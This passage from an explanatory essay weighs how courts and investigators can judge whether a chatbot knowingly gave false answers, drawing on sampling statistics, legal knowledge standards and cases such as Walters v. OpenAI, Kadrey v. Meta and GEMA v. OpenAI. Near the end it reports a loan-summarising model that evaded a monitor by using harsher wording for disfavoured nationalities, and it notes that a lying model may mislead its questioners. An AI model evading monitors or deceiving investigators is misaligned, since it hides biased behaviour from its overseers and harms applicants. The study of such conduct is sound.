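That figure is valid only if the five answers are independent. If the user asked five times in one conversation, each later answer had the first falsehood in its input and was likely to agree with it, an effect known as snowballing. Suppose that an honest model repeats its error 80 percent of the time after making it once. Each repetition then multiplies the ratio by only 0.9/0.8, so after five false answers it is 18 × 1.125⁴, or about 29 to 1. The investigator can measure this repetition rate by placing the same false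 reply in a neutral conversation and asking the follow-up questions many times.

Resampling a single prompt has a similar limit. Twenty replies to the disputed prompt are independent draws from one distribution, so they measure that distribution well, but they all share the same wording. They can't show whether the incentive or some accidental phrase caused the errors. An investigator might write ten versions of the prompt and sample 20 replies to each. If half of the variation in the replies lies between versions, the 200 replies carry only as much information about the average effect as 19 independent ones:

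$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{200}{1 + (20-1)\times 0.5} \approx 19$$

Extra versions are therefore worth more than extra replies to the same one.

False answers about different facts are even more informative if they err in the same direction. Suppose a shop's chatbot makes ten errors about ten products, in separate conversations, and all ten favour the shop. If accidental errors were equally likely to favour either side, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The pattern would be strong evidence that something tied to the shop's interests was shaping the answers, but that could be either an intention to mislead or a habit learned from sales copy.

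## How certain must someone be to count as knowing in law?

Courts often have to decide whether someone knew that a statement was false, and they don't require the person to have been certain. Philosophers still disagree about whether any confidence short of certainty is enough for knowledge, but judges and legislators have had to settle what is enough for particular purposes. They have done so with phrases such as "high probability" instead of percentages.

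Suppose three people each sell a car that has been in a crash and tell the buyer that it has never been in one. Ruth was 95 percent sure that her car had crashed, and Owen was 60 percent sure that his had. Carol thought her statement was probably true but saw a 40 percent chance that it was false.

### Awareness of a high probability

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has the most direct rule. When a crime requires knowledge of some fact, a person has that knowledge if he is aware of a "high probability" that the fact is so, unless he sincerely believes the opposite. Delaware has adopted the rule almost word for word, in the Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025).

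By this test, Ruth knew that her car had crashed, even though she thought there was a 1 in 20 chance she was wrong. Owen probably didn't know, because few people would call 60 percent a high probability. Carol clearly didn't know.

The exception is puzzling if belief is simply confidence above some level, because then nobody could think a fact highly probable and also believe that it doesn't exist. It makes more sense if awareness of a high probability can mean recognising how strong the evidence is. For example, a mother may see that the evidence against her son is strong and still sincerely believe that he is innocent, in which case she doesn't know, under the Code, that he is guilty.

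The Code has a stricter test for the results of an act. Someone knowingly causes a result only if he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. The falsity of Ruth's statement is a circumstance, not a result, so being aware of a high probability is enough in her case.

### Why recklessness covers the middle

Under the Code, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The risk has no fixed size, but depends on the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about. Ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Owen is clearly reckless, because he thought his statement was more likely false than true and had no good reason to make it. Carol may be reckless too, because a 40 percent chance of misleading a buyer about a crash is large and she could have avoided it by saying she wasn't sure.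 The same confidence would be harmless in a casual argument about football. A seller who never noticed the risk, but should have, is negligent rather than reckless.

Two other provisions reduce the need to distinguish knowledge from recklessness. Under one, proof that someone acted knowingly also establishes recklessness. Under the other, recklessness is enough if a law doesn't specify the mental state for part of an offence. A court therefore has to decide whether Owen's 60 percent counts as knowledge only if the offence specifically requires knowledge.

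Defamation law has a similar structure. In the United States, a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not" (*New York Times v. Sullivan*, 1964). The term does not refer to spite. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court described the required state of mind as a high degree of awareness that the statement is probably false. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), it described a defendant who actually had serious doubts about the truth.

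Owen fits both descriptions, but Carol fits only one. Her 40 percent doubt was surely serious, but she wasn't aware of probable falsity because she thought her statement was probably true. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) explains the rule in terms of serious doubts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the order in the ChatGPT case discussed below referred to a defendant who "was aware of the likelihood [it] was circulating false information". Carol would have a better chance of avoiding liability under that wording.

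In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the leading English fraud case, the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They honestly thought the official consent it needed was a formality, but the authorities refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud. A false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it is true, or doesn't care whether it is true. Owen is liable under this rule whether or not he "knew", because he didn't believe what he told the buyer. Carol's case depends on whether 60 percent confidence is an honest belief.

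The US False Claims Act, which applies to people who submit false claims for government money, goes furthest because its definition of "knowingly" includes recklessness. The main recent ruling on it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Two groups of pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes. According to the people suing, Safeway charged $10 for 94 percent of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug, but reported prices as high as $108. The lower court had ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the higher price, whatever the companies themselves thought. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, holding that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant thought when submitting the claim, not on what someone else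 might have thought or what the defendant came to think later.

As the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Clarifies Knowledge Requirement for False Claims Act Liability* quotes the opinion, the people suing could succeed by showing any of three things about the companies:

- they actually knew that their reported prices were wrong;
- they were aware of a substantial risk of this and intentionally avoided finding out;
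- they were aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submitted the claims anyway.

A supplier with Owen's doubts would therefore act "knowingly". One with Carol's doubts probably would too, but experts quoted in *High Court Opens Up Uncertainty On FCA Recklessness* (Wilson and Overley, 2023) on the day of the ruling said it did not make clear which risks are substantial and unjustifiable.

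The table applies each standard to the sellers' levels of confidence, whatever kind of case the standard comes from. The answers are interpretations because none of the standards specifies a percentage.

| Standard | Ruth: 95% sure the statement was false | Owen: 60% sure it was false | Carol: 60% sure it was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, knowledge | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Model Penal Code, recklessness | Yes | Yes | Depends on the stakes |
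| Defamation, awareness of probable falsity | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Defamation, serious doubts | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Fraud, no honest belief | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| False Claims Act | Yes | Yes | Probably |

All of these civil claims also require the statement to be false. If it turned out that Owen's car had never crashed, the buyer would have no fraud claim, although Owen would still have told what Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood.

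### How sure the court must be

Owen's 60 percent is his own level of certainty, which a court has to infer from evidence. How sure the court must be is a separate matter. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that something is more likely than not. Proving actual malice requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A passage in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* equates this with convincing the factfinder of guilt "with utmost certainty".

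Let $c$ be the speaker's confidence that the statement was false, $t$ the confidence that the legal standard requires, and $s$ the degree of certainty that the court needs. The speaker's state of mind is then proved if

$$P(c \ge t \mid \text{evidence}) \ge s$$

The standards of proof have no official numbers, but for illustration $s$ could be just over 50 percent for "more likely than not", 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 95 percent for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose that a garage emailed Ruth about the crash repairs, and that the court thinks it 70 percent likely that she read the email. If she did, she was 95 percent sure that the car had crashed. If she didn't, she thought the chance was only 5 percent. The buyer has then shown that Ruth more likely than not knew, but not by clear and convincing evidence, and a prosecutor couldn't prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

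Averaging the two possibilities into a confidence of 68 percent would wrongly make Ruth look like Owen. She was either almost certain that she was lying or honestly mistaken.

Now suppose Owen wrote in his diary on the day of the sale that he was 60 percent sure the car had crashed. The court can be nearly certain of his state of mind. That proves recklessness even beyond reasonable doubt, but it probably doesn't prove knowledge to any standard, because better evidence that he was 60 percent sure doesn't make him any surer. A chatbot's correct-answer rate doesn't directly measure either $c$ or $s$.

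### Whose knowledge counts when software speaks

These rules were written for people. The Model Penal Code's definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, but a corporation acts through its staff. In defamation cases against an organisation, the claimant must show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. The Dallas Bar Association asks how a doctrine about a human's subjective state of mind can apply to a language model. So far, judges have avoided the question by looking at the state of mind of the AI company's employees.

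*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American ruling in such a case to follow evidence-gathering. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a firearms news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read documents online, but after further attempts it produced a summary that falsely said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, but Walters sued OpenAI.

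In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI. She held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings, would not have taken the summary as fact, that Walters had admitted he suffered no damage, and that he had not proved fault. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, quotes her finding that there was no evidence that anyone at the company had "any way of knowing that the output Riehl received would probably be false". Her reasoning did not involve the probabilities inside the model.

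Walters argued that OpenAI was reckless because it knew that ChatGPT had "a proclivity to invent lies" and kept it online, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. Cason rejected a similar argument about negligence. In a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she wrote that holding publishers liable merely because they know they can make mistakes would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

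The disagreement is partly about which probability to use. If a company knows that its chatbot has case B's 5 percent error rate, its staff can be practically certain that many replies are false. But if they know nothing else about a particular reply, they should think it 95 percent likely to be true. Cason looked at the single reply. If knowing that some statements are false were enough to count as knowing in law, any newspaper that counted its corrections would be knowingly publishing falsehoods.

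The 5 percent figure may also be wrong for a particular request. ChatGPT invented the accusation after Riehl repeatedly asked it to read a link that it couldn't open. If OpenAI's staff had known that ChatGPT usually made up the contents in that situation, they would have had reason to think such a summary was probably false, and Walters would have had a stronger case.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the suit was too weak to offer much guidance. He reads the ruling as implying that steps to reduce invented answers rule out actual malice. That seems too broad, because a company can work hard to reduce errors in general and still knowingly leave a particular falsehood uncorrected.

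### A company that has been told

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* concerns that situation, and on 24 July 2026 Adams (2026) refused to dismiss it. Robert Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. He says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared.

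This is a limited victory, because at this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers only whether he could possibly succeed. Google argued that Starbuck had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, but Adams replied that this standard applies to proof at a later stage. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't decide that question. The Georgia court had also refused to dismiss Walters's case at first (Calvert, 2025, *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*), but Walters lost after both sides had gathered evidence.

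The two cases do differ on knowledge. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have expected the false summary, whereas Starbuck alleges that Google had notice and did nothing. He must eventually show that the people responsible for the statements acted with actual malice, and Google objected that he had written to its lawyers and not its engineers. Adams found few precedents on how this requirement applies to AI, and wasn't convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the tools' output.

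Receiving notice also changes what the company is unsure about. Ruth, Owen and Carol knew what they were saying but were unsure whether it was true. An employee who has read and accepted Starbuck's complaint knows the accusation is false, but may not know whether the chatbot will repeat it. If it appears in 2 percent of replies about him, any given reply probably won't contain it, but every reply that does will be false. The defamation tests assume a publisher who knows what it is publishing, so a court can't tell from them which of these probabilities matters. Adams didn't have to choose between them at this stage.

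Starbuck also relies on the AI's own words, alleging that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. Adams allowed it to count for now, because the system might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. Even if accurate, the admission would be evidence of what people at Google intended, not of malice in the software. Like other chatbot confessions, it is weak evidence unless something else supports it.

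Courts could decide such cases in ways that depend less on what employees knew. A friend-of-the-court brief in the Walters case, described in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, urged the judge to draw on products liability and agency law. In products liability, the central issue is usually whether a product was defective, so a claimant may not need to prove that anyone knew about a particular falsehood. Agency law often attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer. If a court treated a chatbot like an employee in this respect, it would have to decide what the chatbot knew.

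## How have courts treated AI answers that change from run to run?

Judges have so far avoided deciding what a chatbot knew, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but several have had to interpret output that varies when the same prompt is repeated. In 2024, two American judges ran chatbots themselves and drew nearly opposite conclusions from the variation. Courts in California and Munich have since considered models that reproduce a copyrighted text only some of the time or only in altered form.

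### Three sums from one question

*Matter of Weber* (2024), a Surrogate's Court ruling from Saratoga County, New York, concerned a family trust that held a property in the Bahamas until 2022. The beneficiary argued that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that $250,000 had gone into an index fund, and he checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Ranson couldn't remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot relied on or explain how it reached an answer.

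Judge Jonathan Schopf tested Copilot with his own prompt, asking for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021. One court computer returned $949,070.97, a second $948,209.63 and a third a little more than $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences were small, but wrote that any variation "calls into question the reliability and accuracy of Copilot" as a source of evidence.

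He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that the court should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it. There, a New York court decides whether a method is generally accepted in its field. Schopf contrasted Copilot with a DNA program that the state's highest court had accepted after experts explained its formulas and pointed to peer-reviewed articles. His ruling on AI evidence had little effect on the outcome, because he had already rejected Ranson's damages figures for other reasons, including a start date more than three years too early, and had found no breach of duty by the trustee.

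His inference is sound but limited. Once someone has settled how to treat dividends and fees, the question has one right answer, so at most one of the three sums can be right to the cent. The highest and lowest differ by about $2,800, so at least one was wrong by $1,400 or more. That gap is only 0.3 percent of the total, but the error could have been much larger than the gap. For example, Copilot could have been $100,000 out on all three computers. Three identical sums would have removed the judge's stated worry, but they could still have been wrong, because a model can repeat the same error in every sample. Calculating the sum from the fund's published returns would have tested accuracy directly.

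Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate, reliable and good enough for use in court. It replied that experts should check its work, and he concluded that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. He may be right, but a chatbot's description of its own reliability is another sampled reply and doesn't show how often its calculations are wrong.

Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* criticises the ruling for treating AI as a special case. Experts already have to explain their methods, and one who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so the other side can check the assumptions. On this view, Ranson's fault was that he couldn't show his work. Rerunning the prompt is a poor substitute for that, because whether or not the three sums agree, they don't show which returns or fees Copilot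 assumed.

### Thirty definitions of one phrase

Five weeks earlier, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store at gunpoint, apparently without touching the cashier. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone, and the court upheld the longer sentence because its precedents required it. In a separate opinion with no binding force, Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that he had asked ChatGPT what the phrase ordinarily means. He then asked Claude the same question twice. Its replies agreed in substance but differed in length and examples, which made him doubt whether the model had an accurate answer.

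Newsom then put the question ten times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. He opened a new chat every time because Claude's second reply might have depended on the first. Every reply from GPT-4o and Claude mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers. Gemini's replies didn't always use those words, but they involved human touch or some tangible object. Newsom concluded that the thirty replies shared a "common core" and differed mainly in structure and phrasing.

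Newsom gave two reasons for no longer worrying about the variation. First, chatbots vary their replies by default, and when a law clerk set the temperature of an OpenAI model to 0, the definition was much the same. Second, people's answers vary too. If someone stopped every American in the street and asked what "physically restrained" means, the wording would differ, and Newsom would take the part the answers shared to be the ordinary meaning.

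The comparison works for questions about usage, because the meaning of a phrase depends on how people use it, and some variation in the replies may reflect differences among speakers. But the value of an investment doesn't depend on what people say about it. Newsom could therefore be right to welcome a little variation, and Schopf right to distrust it.

Even when the question is how people use a word, thirty replies from three models aren't a survey of thirty people, and ten replies from one model can miss a less common meaning. If a model gives a different definition 20 percent of the time, about 11 percent of ten-reply experiments would never show it.

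The wording of the question also matters. Newsom asked for a definition, and he acknowledged that academic studies had instead asked models to apply a phrase to facts and decide the case. Replies can give the same definition and still reach different results in a case. Several of the thirty included confining someone to a space or blocking their path, and a model could go either way on whether a robber's gun does that to a cashier behind a counter. If Newsom had asked a model ten times whether this cashier was physically restrained, it might have said yes six times.

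### A passage that appears in 60 percent of tests

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the federal court for the Northern District of California considered tests of whether Meta's Llama models would repeat passages from books. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training the models on their books without permission. Meta had trained the models not to repeat certain text. Its expert used prompts designed to force out training text, but couldn't get more than 50 tokens of the authors' books from any model. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of tests from the Llama model most prone to repetition.

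Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama "to read or otherwise meaningfully access" the books. The 60 percent rate didn't help the authors because the issue was fair use, a defence to copyright claims that depends heavily on harm to the market for the original. Fifty tokens are a few lines of a novel. Even if Llama could have continued with a 60 percent chance of getting each further block of 50 tokens right, it would have produced 500 tokens in a row only about 0.6 percent of the time. The law firm Finnegan likewise summarises the ruling as finding that the ability to produce tiny portions under manipulation did not threaten the market. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he stressed that the authors had failed to develop the right argument and that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

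The 60 percent in *Kadrey* may not be the same kind of figure as the 60 percent in case A. A model could succeed in 60 percent of tests because it repeats six out of ten passages every time and the other four never, or because it repeats every passage six times in ten. Only the second would be like case A. Short summaries can leave out the rate. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, says that Llama did not regurgitate any works, which is true of whole books but not of 50-token passages.

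The ruling also doesn't decide whether Llama contains the books. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, it doesn't analyze whether a model's weights are themselves copies. The low reproduction rate couldn't have settled whether the books are stored in the model, because training a model not to repeat a passage can lower the rate while leaving the passage stored. The rate therefore partly measures how well Meta's precautions worked. Similarly, a model trained to avoid a subject may have a low correct-answer rate on questions it has the information to answer.

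### The chance of a passage within n tries

Researchers who study memorisation have a measure for text that comes out only sometimes. A simple test gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether greedy decoding continues it word for word. This produces a yes or a no, and it misses passages that a user could easily get by pressing the regenerate button a few times. Hayes and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure the probability instead. If the passage consists of tokens $t_1$ to $t_m$ after a prompt $x$, the chance that one sample reproduces it exactly is

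$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

and the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance in one try | At least once in 10 tries | At least once in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.99% | practically 100% | 4 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

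Anyone with the token probabilities can calculate $p$ without drawing samples. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues applied the measure to books, using 50-token passages and a cut-off of 50 percent. To reach that cut-off, a model must get 50 tokens right in a row, which requires giving the right token an average probability of about 98.6 percent. A 50 percent chance of repeating a long passage shows that the model has stored the text much more firmly than a 50 percent chance of giving a one-word answer does.

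The cut-off is a convention, like the threshold rules for knowledge. A passage with a 40 percent chance of appearing in one try falls below it, but has a 99.4 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten tries. Whether that passage should count depends on if the concern is what one user will probably receive or what a persistent user can extract.

The second formula also works for facts if the correct-answer rate replaces $p$. The first formula needs changing because it covers only one exact wording, and a model can state a height in many ways. An investigator would have to add up the probabilities of all the correct answers to get the correct-answer rate.

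### Lyrics and melodies in the weights

A German court has decided that a model can contain a text. GEMA, which manages the rights of German composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's words were, and it reproduced the lyrics with changes. Some of the tests used customised versions of the chatbot, with an instruction describing it as an expert who knew all song lyrics.

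In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I, a regional court in Munich, ruled mostly for GEMA in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the judgment's headnotes, a court can find that a model has memorised a work by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. Nobody has to locate the work as a distinct record in the model, because it can be fixed in the parameters even when split up among them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* explains that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* adds that the copy doesn't have to be exact and that what matters is whether users can reproduce the text in practice. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's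 higher regional court.

The word "reproducible" doesn't specify how often an answer appears, and OpenAI's chatbot doesn't give the same reply every time. GEMA argued that the model is deterministic and that the variation comes only from the decoder, which OpenAI designed. According to the same judgment, users of OpenAI's programming interface can request the model's probabilities, which temperature and sampling don't affect.

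LG München I (2026) returned to the subject on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, whose software generates music. The court now includes GEMA's contention from the first case among the background facts of its judgment, and specifies that the network's internal state, parameters and inputs must be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's results suggest that a busy server may not meet that condition.

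The Suno case also involved repeated runs, on a larger scale. To get the recordings at issue, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, its title and a musical style, but no melody. They entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so the 176 prompts should have produced 352 recordings. GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing recordings and that it had submitted the clearest example for each song. The court ordered Suno, among other things, to stop reproducing the songs in Germany by storing them in a model's parameters.

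Choosing the best of 352 recordings would badly mislead people about what a typical user receives. If only 1 percent of the recordings were as close to the original as the one submitted, GEMA would still have had a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that close. With the eight recordings for "Mambo No. 5", the chance would have been 8 percent.

The selection matters less for showing that a model contains a song, provided that a match of that quality couldn't arise by accident. Accident is easier to rule out for a long lyric than for a tune, because pop melodies often share short phrases. The more recordings GEMA made, the more likely it was to find an accidental resemblance. GEMA argued that accident was ruled out and that the lyrics in the prompt fixed only the stress of the syllables. Assessing that argument still requires the number of attempts and the whole range of outputs.

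### Containing a text and knowing a fact

Some of this reasoning also applies to claims that a model knew an answer. The Munich court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, in effect relying on the low chance of guessing them. A model that had not been trained on a lyric would almost never produce it, so even a 2 percent reproduction rate would show that the model had stored it. A rare surname or an exact date can support the same inference, though less strongly. The height of Mount Bartle Frere can't, because the chance of guessing it may be as high as 50 percent.

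The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for outputs produced by simple requests, but said that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes the output. Neutral questions are similarly important in tests of knowledge, because a prompt that supplies most of the answer shows little about what the model had stored.

But a model can contain a statement without knowing it, since copyright law doesn't require belief for something to count as a copy. A model trained on old and new web pages about the mountain may be able to reproduce one page that gives 1,622 metres and another that gives 1,611. It would then contain both statements, but it can't know both, because they can't both be true.

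A model that contains a text contains it on every run. If a lyric appears in one reply out of 50, it was in the weights during the other 49 too, so one successful run is enough to prove it is there. The Munich court could therefore leave open exactly how memorisation works, as the passage that Taylor Wessing translates shows. But a user who says that a chatbot knew better is making a claim about one reply, so an investigator also has to ask what produced that reply.

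The two ideas also differ in how much small errors matter. A lyric with a few changed words can still infringe copyright, but a height with one wrong digit is false.

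## What can an adjudicator conclude from a 60 percent or a 95 percent rate?

An adjudicator is the judge, regulator or review panel that rules on a complaint. Even though philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, the adjudicator has to decide whether the model had the right answer and whether it knowingly gave the user a false one.

### Four kinds of question

The same rate can support different findings, depending on the question the adjudicator must decide. The table assumes 100 independent replies to a neutral question, with the user's settings. In the last row, the rate is 60 or 95 percent with the neutral question but falls to 10 percent when the prompt gives the model a reason to answer falsely.

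| Setting | Did the model have the answer, at 60 percent? | Did the model have the answer, at 95 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Not shown | Probably, if it also gets the reversed question right |
| Open question with one rival answer | It had picked up both answers and leaned towards the right one | Yes, for most purposes |
| Open question with scattered errors | Probably, but it didn't state it reliably | Yes |
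| Rate collapses when there is an incentive | As in whichever row above fits the question | Yes, with the same proviso for yes/no questions |

On a yes/no question, the finding depends on how the model answers the reversed question described earlier. Suppose the model correctly says no in 60 of 100 replies when the investigator asks whether Mount Bartle Frere is higher than 1,615 metres. If it also says no 60 times when asked whether the mountain is lower, it averages 50 percent over the two questions, and nothing suggests that it knows the height. A 95 percent rate can fail the same check, because a model that says no 95 times to either question gets the reversed one right only five times. The content of a false reply gives no further evidence, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer.

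With one rival answer, the false reply again doesn't help the adjudicator tell a chance error from a lie, because both would give 1,622 metres. At 60 percent, the adjudicator can find that the model had come across the right height, but not that it knew which height was right. Asking the model for every published height and the source of each could change that. If the model explains in nearly every reply that a newer survey replaced the figure of 1,622, it has the information it needs to choose between the two heights, and the adjudicator should move towards finding that it knew. The new question mustn't mention either height or the survey, because that would give away part of the answer.

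A false reply is much more informative when the model's errors are scattered across many wrong answers. Suppose a user asks a shop's chatbot which of 41 child seats came top in a safety test, and it says the winner was the shop's own brand. When asked neutrally, the model names the right seat 60 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. The adjudicator can conclude that the model had probably learned the result, because guessing would almost never produce 60 percent. She can also ask why this user received the one wrong answer that profits the shop. The investigator should rerun the user's conversation 100 times. If the shop's brand comes up once or twice, an unlucky draw is the best explanation, and if it comes up 50 times, something in that conversation favours it. The same test applies when the neutral rate is 95 percent.

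In the last setting the comparison has already been made, but the neutral rate still matters. After again subtracting the errors that would have happened anyway, the investigator can attribute 85 of the 90 false replies (94 percent) to the incentive when the neutral rate is 95 percent, but only 50 (56 percent) when it is 60 percent. In the second case, an adjudicator can be nearly certain that the incentive distorts the chatbot's answers, but can conclude only that it is slightly more likely than not to have caused this particular false reply.

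Even then, she has found only that the prompt changed the answer. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The biased training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a learned habit of harsher wording than a plan to conceal its reasons, because the training was so narrow.

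A follow-up question may help to tell these apart. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, in a message meant to remove the pressure to lie, whether each of its replies from their MASK benchmark had been true. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6 percent of the cases they compared. This supports the labels as a group, but Smith and colleagues warn that a model sustaining a lie may also mislead anyone who questions it.

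### Why 60 percent correct isn't a 60 percent chance that the model knew

It's tempting to read case A as a 60 percent chance that the model knew, which would be enough to win most civil cases.

The rate measures how often the model gives the right answer, whereas the adjudicator needs the probability that a certain description of the model is true. A 60 percent rate would mean a 60 percent probability that the model knew the answer if the investigator had drawn one model at random from 100, of which 60 knew it and 40 didn't. But a single model produced all 100 replies, so the rate and the probability can differ greatly. Suppose the adjudicator counts a model as knowing only if it would be right at least 90 percent of the time. After 60 correct replies out of 100, the probability that this model qualifies is practically zero. If she asks only whether it has learned anything about the answer,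 and the wrong replies were scattered over forty alternatives, the probability is practically 100 percent, since a guesser would be right about twice in 100 tries.

For a yes/no question, 60 correct replies out of 100 are moderate evidence that the model leans towards the truth. That result is about 7.5 times as likely from a model whose true rate is 60 percent as from one that guesses at random. An adjudicator who began with even odds between those two possibilities would end up 88 percent sure that the model leaned towards the truth, but so slight a lean falls far short of knowing the answer.

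Besides, everyone agrees that the disputed reply was false, so the chance that a reply is true is no longer in question.

### The gatecrasher and the unseen bus

Legal scholars have long argued about whether a high probability is enough for a finding against someone. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can testify about whether any particular spectator paid. The probability that a given spectator didn't pay is 0.501, so a court that asks only what is more likely than not would order him to pay. By the same reasoning, it would order all 1,000 to pay, including the 499 who already had.

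A similar problem arose in a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc* (Spalding, 1945). At about one in the morning in February 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith's car off a road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could say little about the bus except that it was large, but she showed that only Rapid Transit was licensed to run buses on that route and that its timetable had buses on the road around that time. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the state's highest court upheld it because at most the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim. Courts haven't been entirely consistent, though. In 1980 a Michigan appeals court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with its logo, because Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks.

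Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses the same two numbers as cases A and B. In one of her examples, a weaving taxi causes an accident, and the only evidence against the Red Cab company is that it ran six of every ten cabs in town that night. In the other, two men independently shoot at an enemy. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The probability that Tice fired it is 95 percent, yet Thomson expects her readers to be uneasy about convicting him of murder. In her view, a higher probability wouldn't help if it came only from Tice firing more pellets, because a jury that correctly convicted him would still be right only by luck.

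She thinks the missing element is evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. Testimony that the cab looked red would qualify, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way to the witness. News that Red Cab's drivers had got drunk at a company party that evening would also qualify, because the party would explain the accident. Such evidence can mislead, and it may even be less reliable than a good statistic. But if it is sound, it works like a guarantee, and a verdict that rests on it isn't right by luck.

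*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two kinds of evidence that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In one case, a witness who is right 70 percent of the time identifies the bus. In the other, the company owns 70 percent of the local buses. Courts accept the witness but usually not the market share, although the probabilities are equal. The paper explains this difference by what it calls sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same.

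They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They say people choosing a legal system for their children should prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent defendants, even if the other's verdicts have a better claim to be knowledge. Their practical reason for distrusting statistics is that convicting on them weakens deterrence. If 98 percent of a crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure alone, someone at the gate will face conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

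### Is a measured rate bare statistics?

Unlike a market share, a correct-answer rate comes from testing the system in dispute. Whether that makes it sufficient evidence depends on what the user is trying to prove with it.

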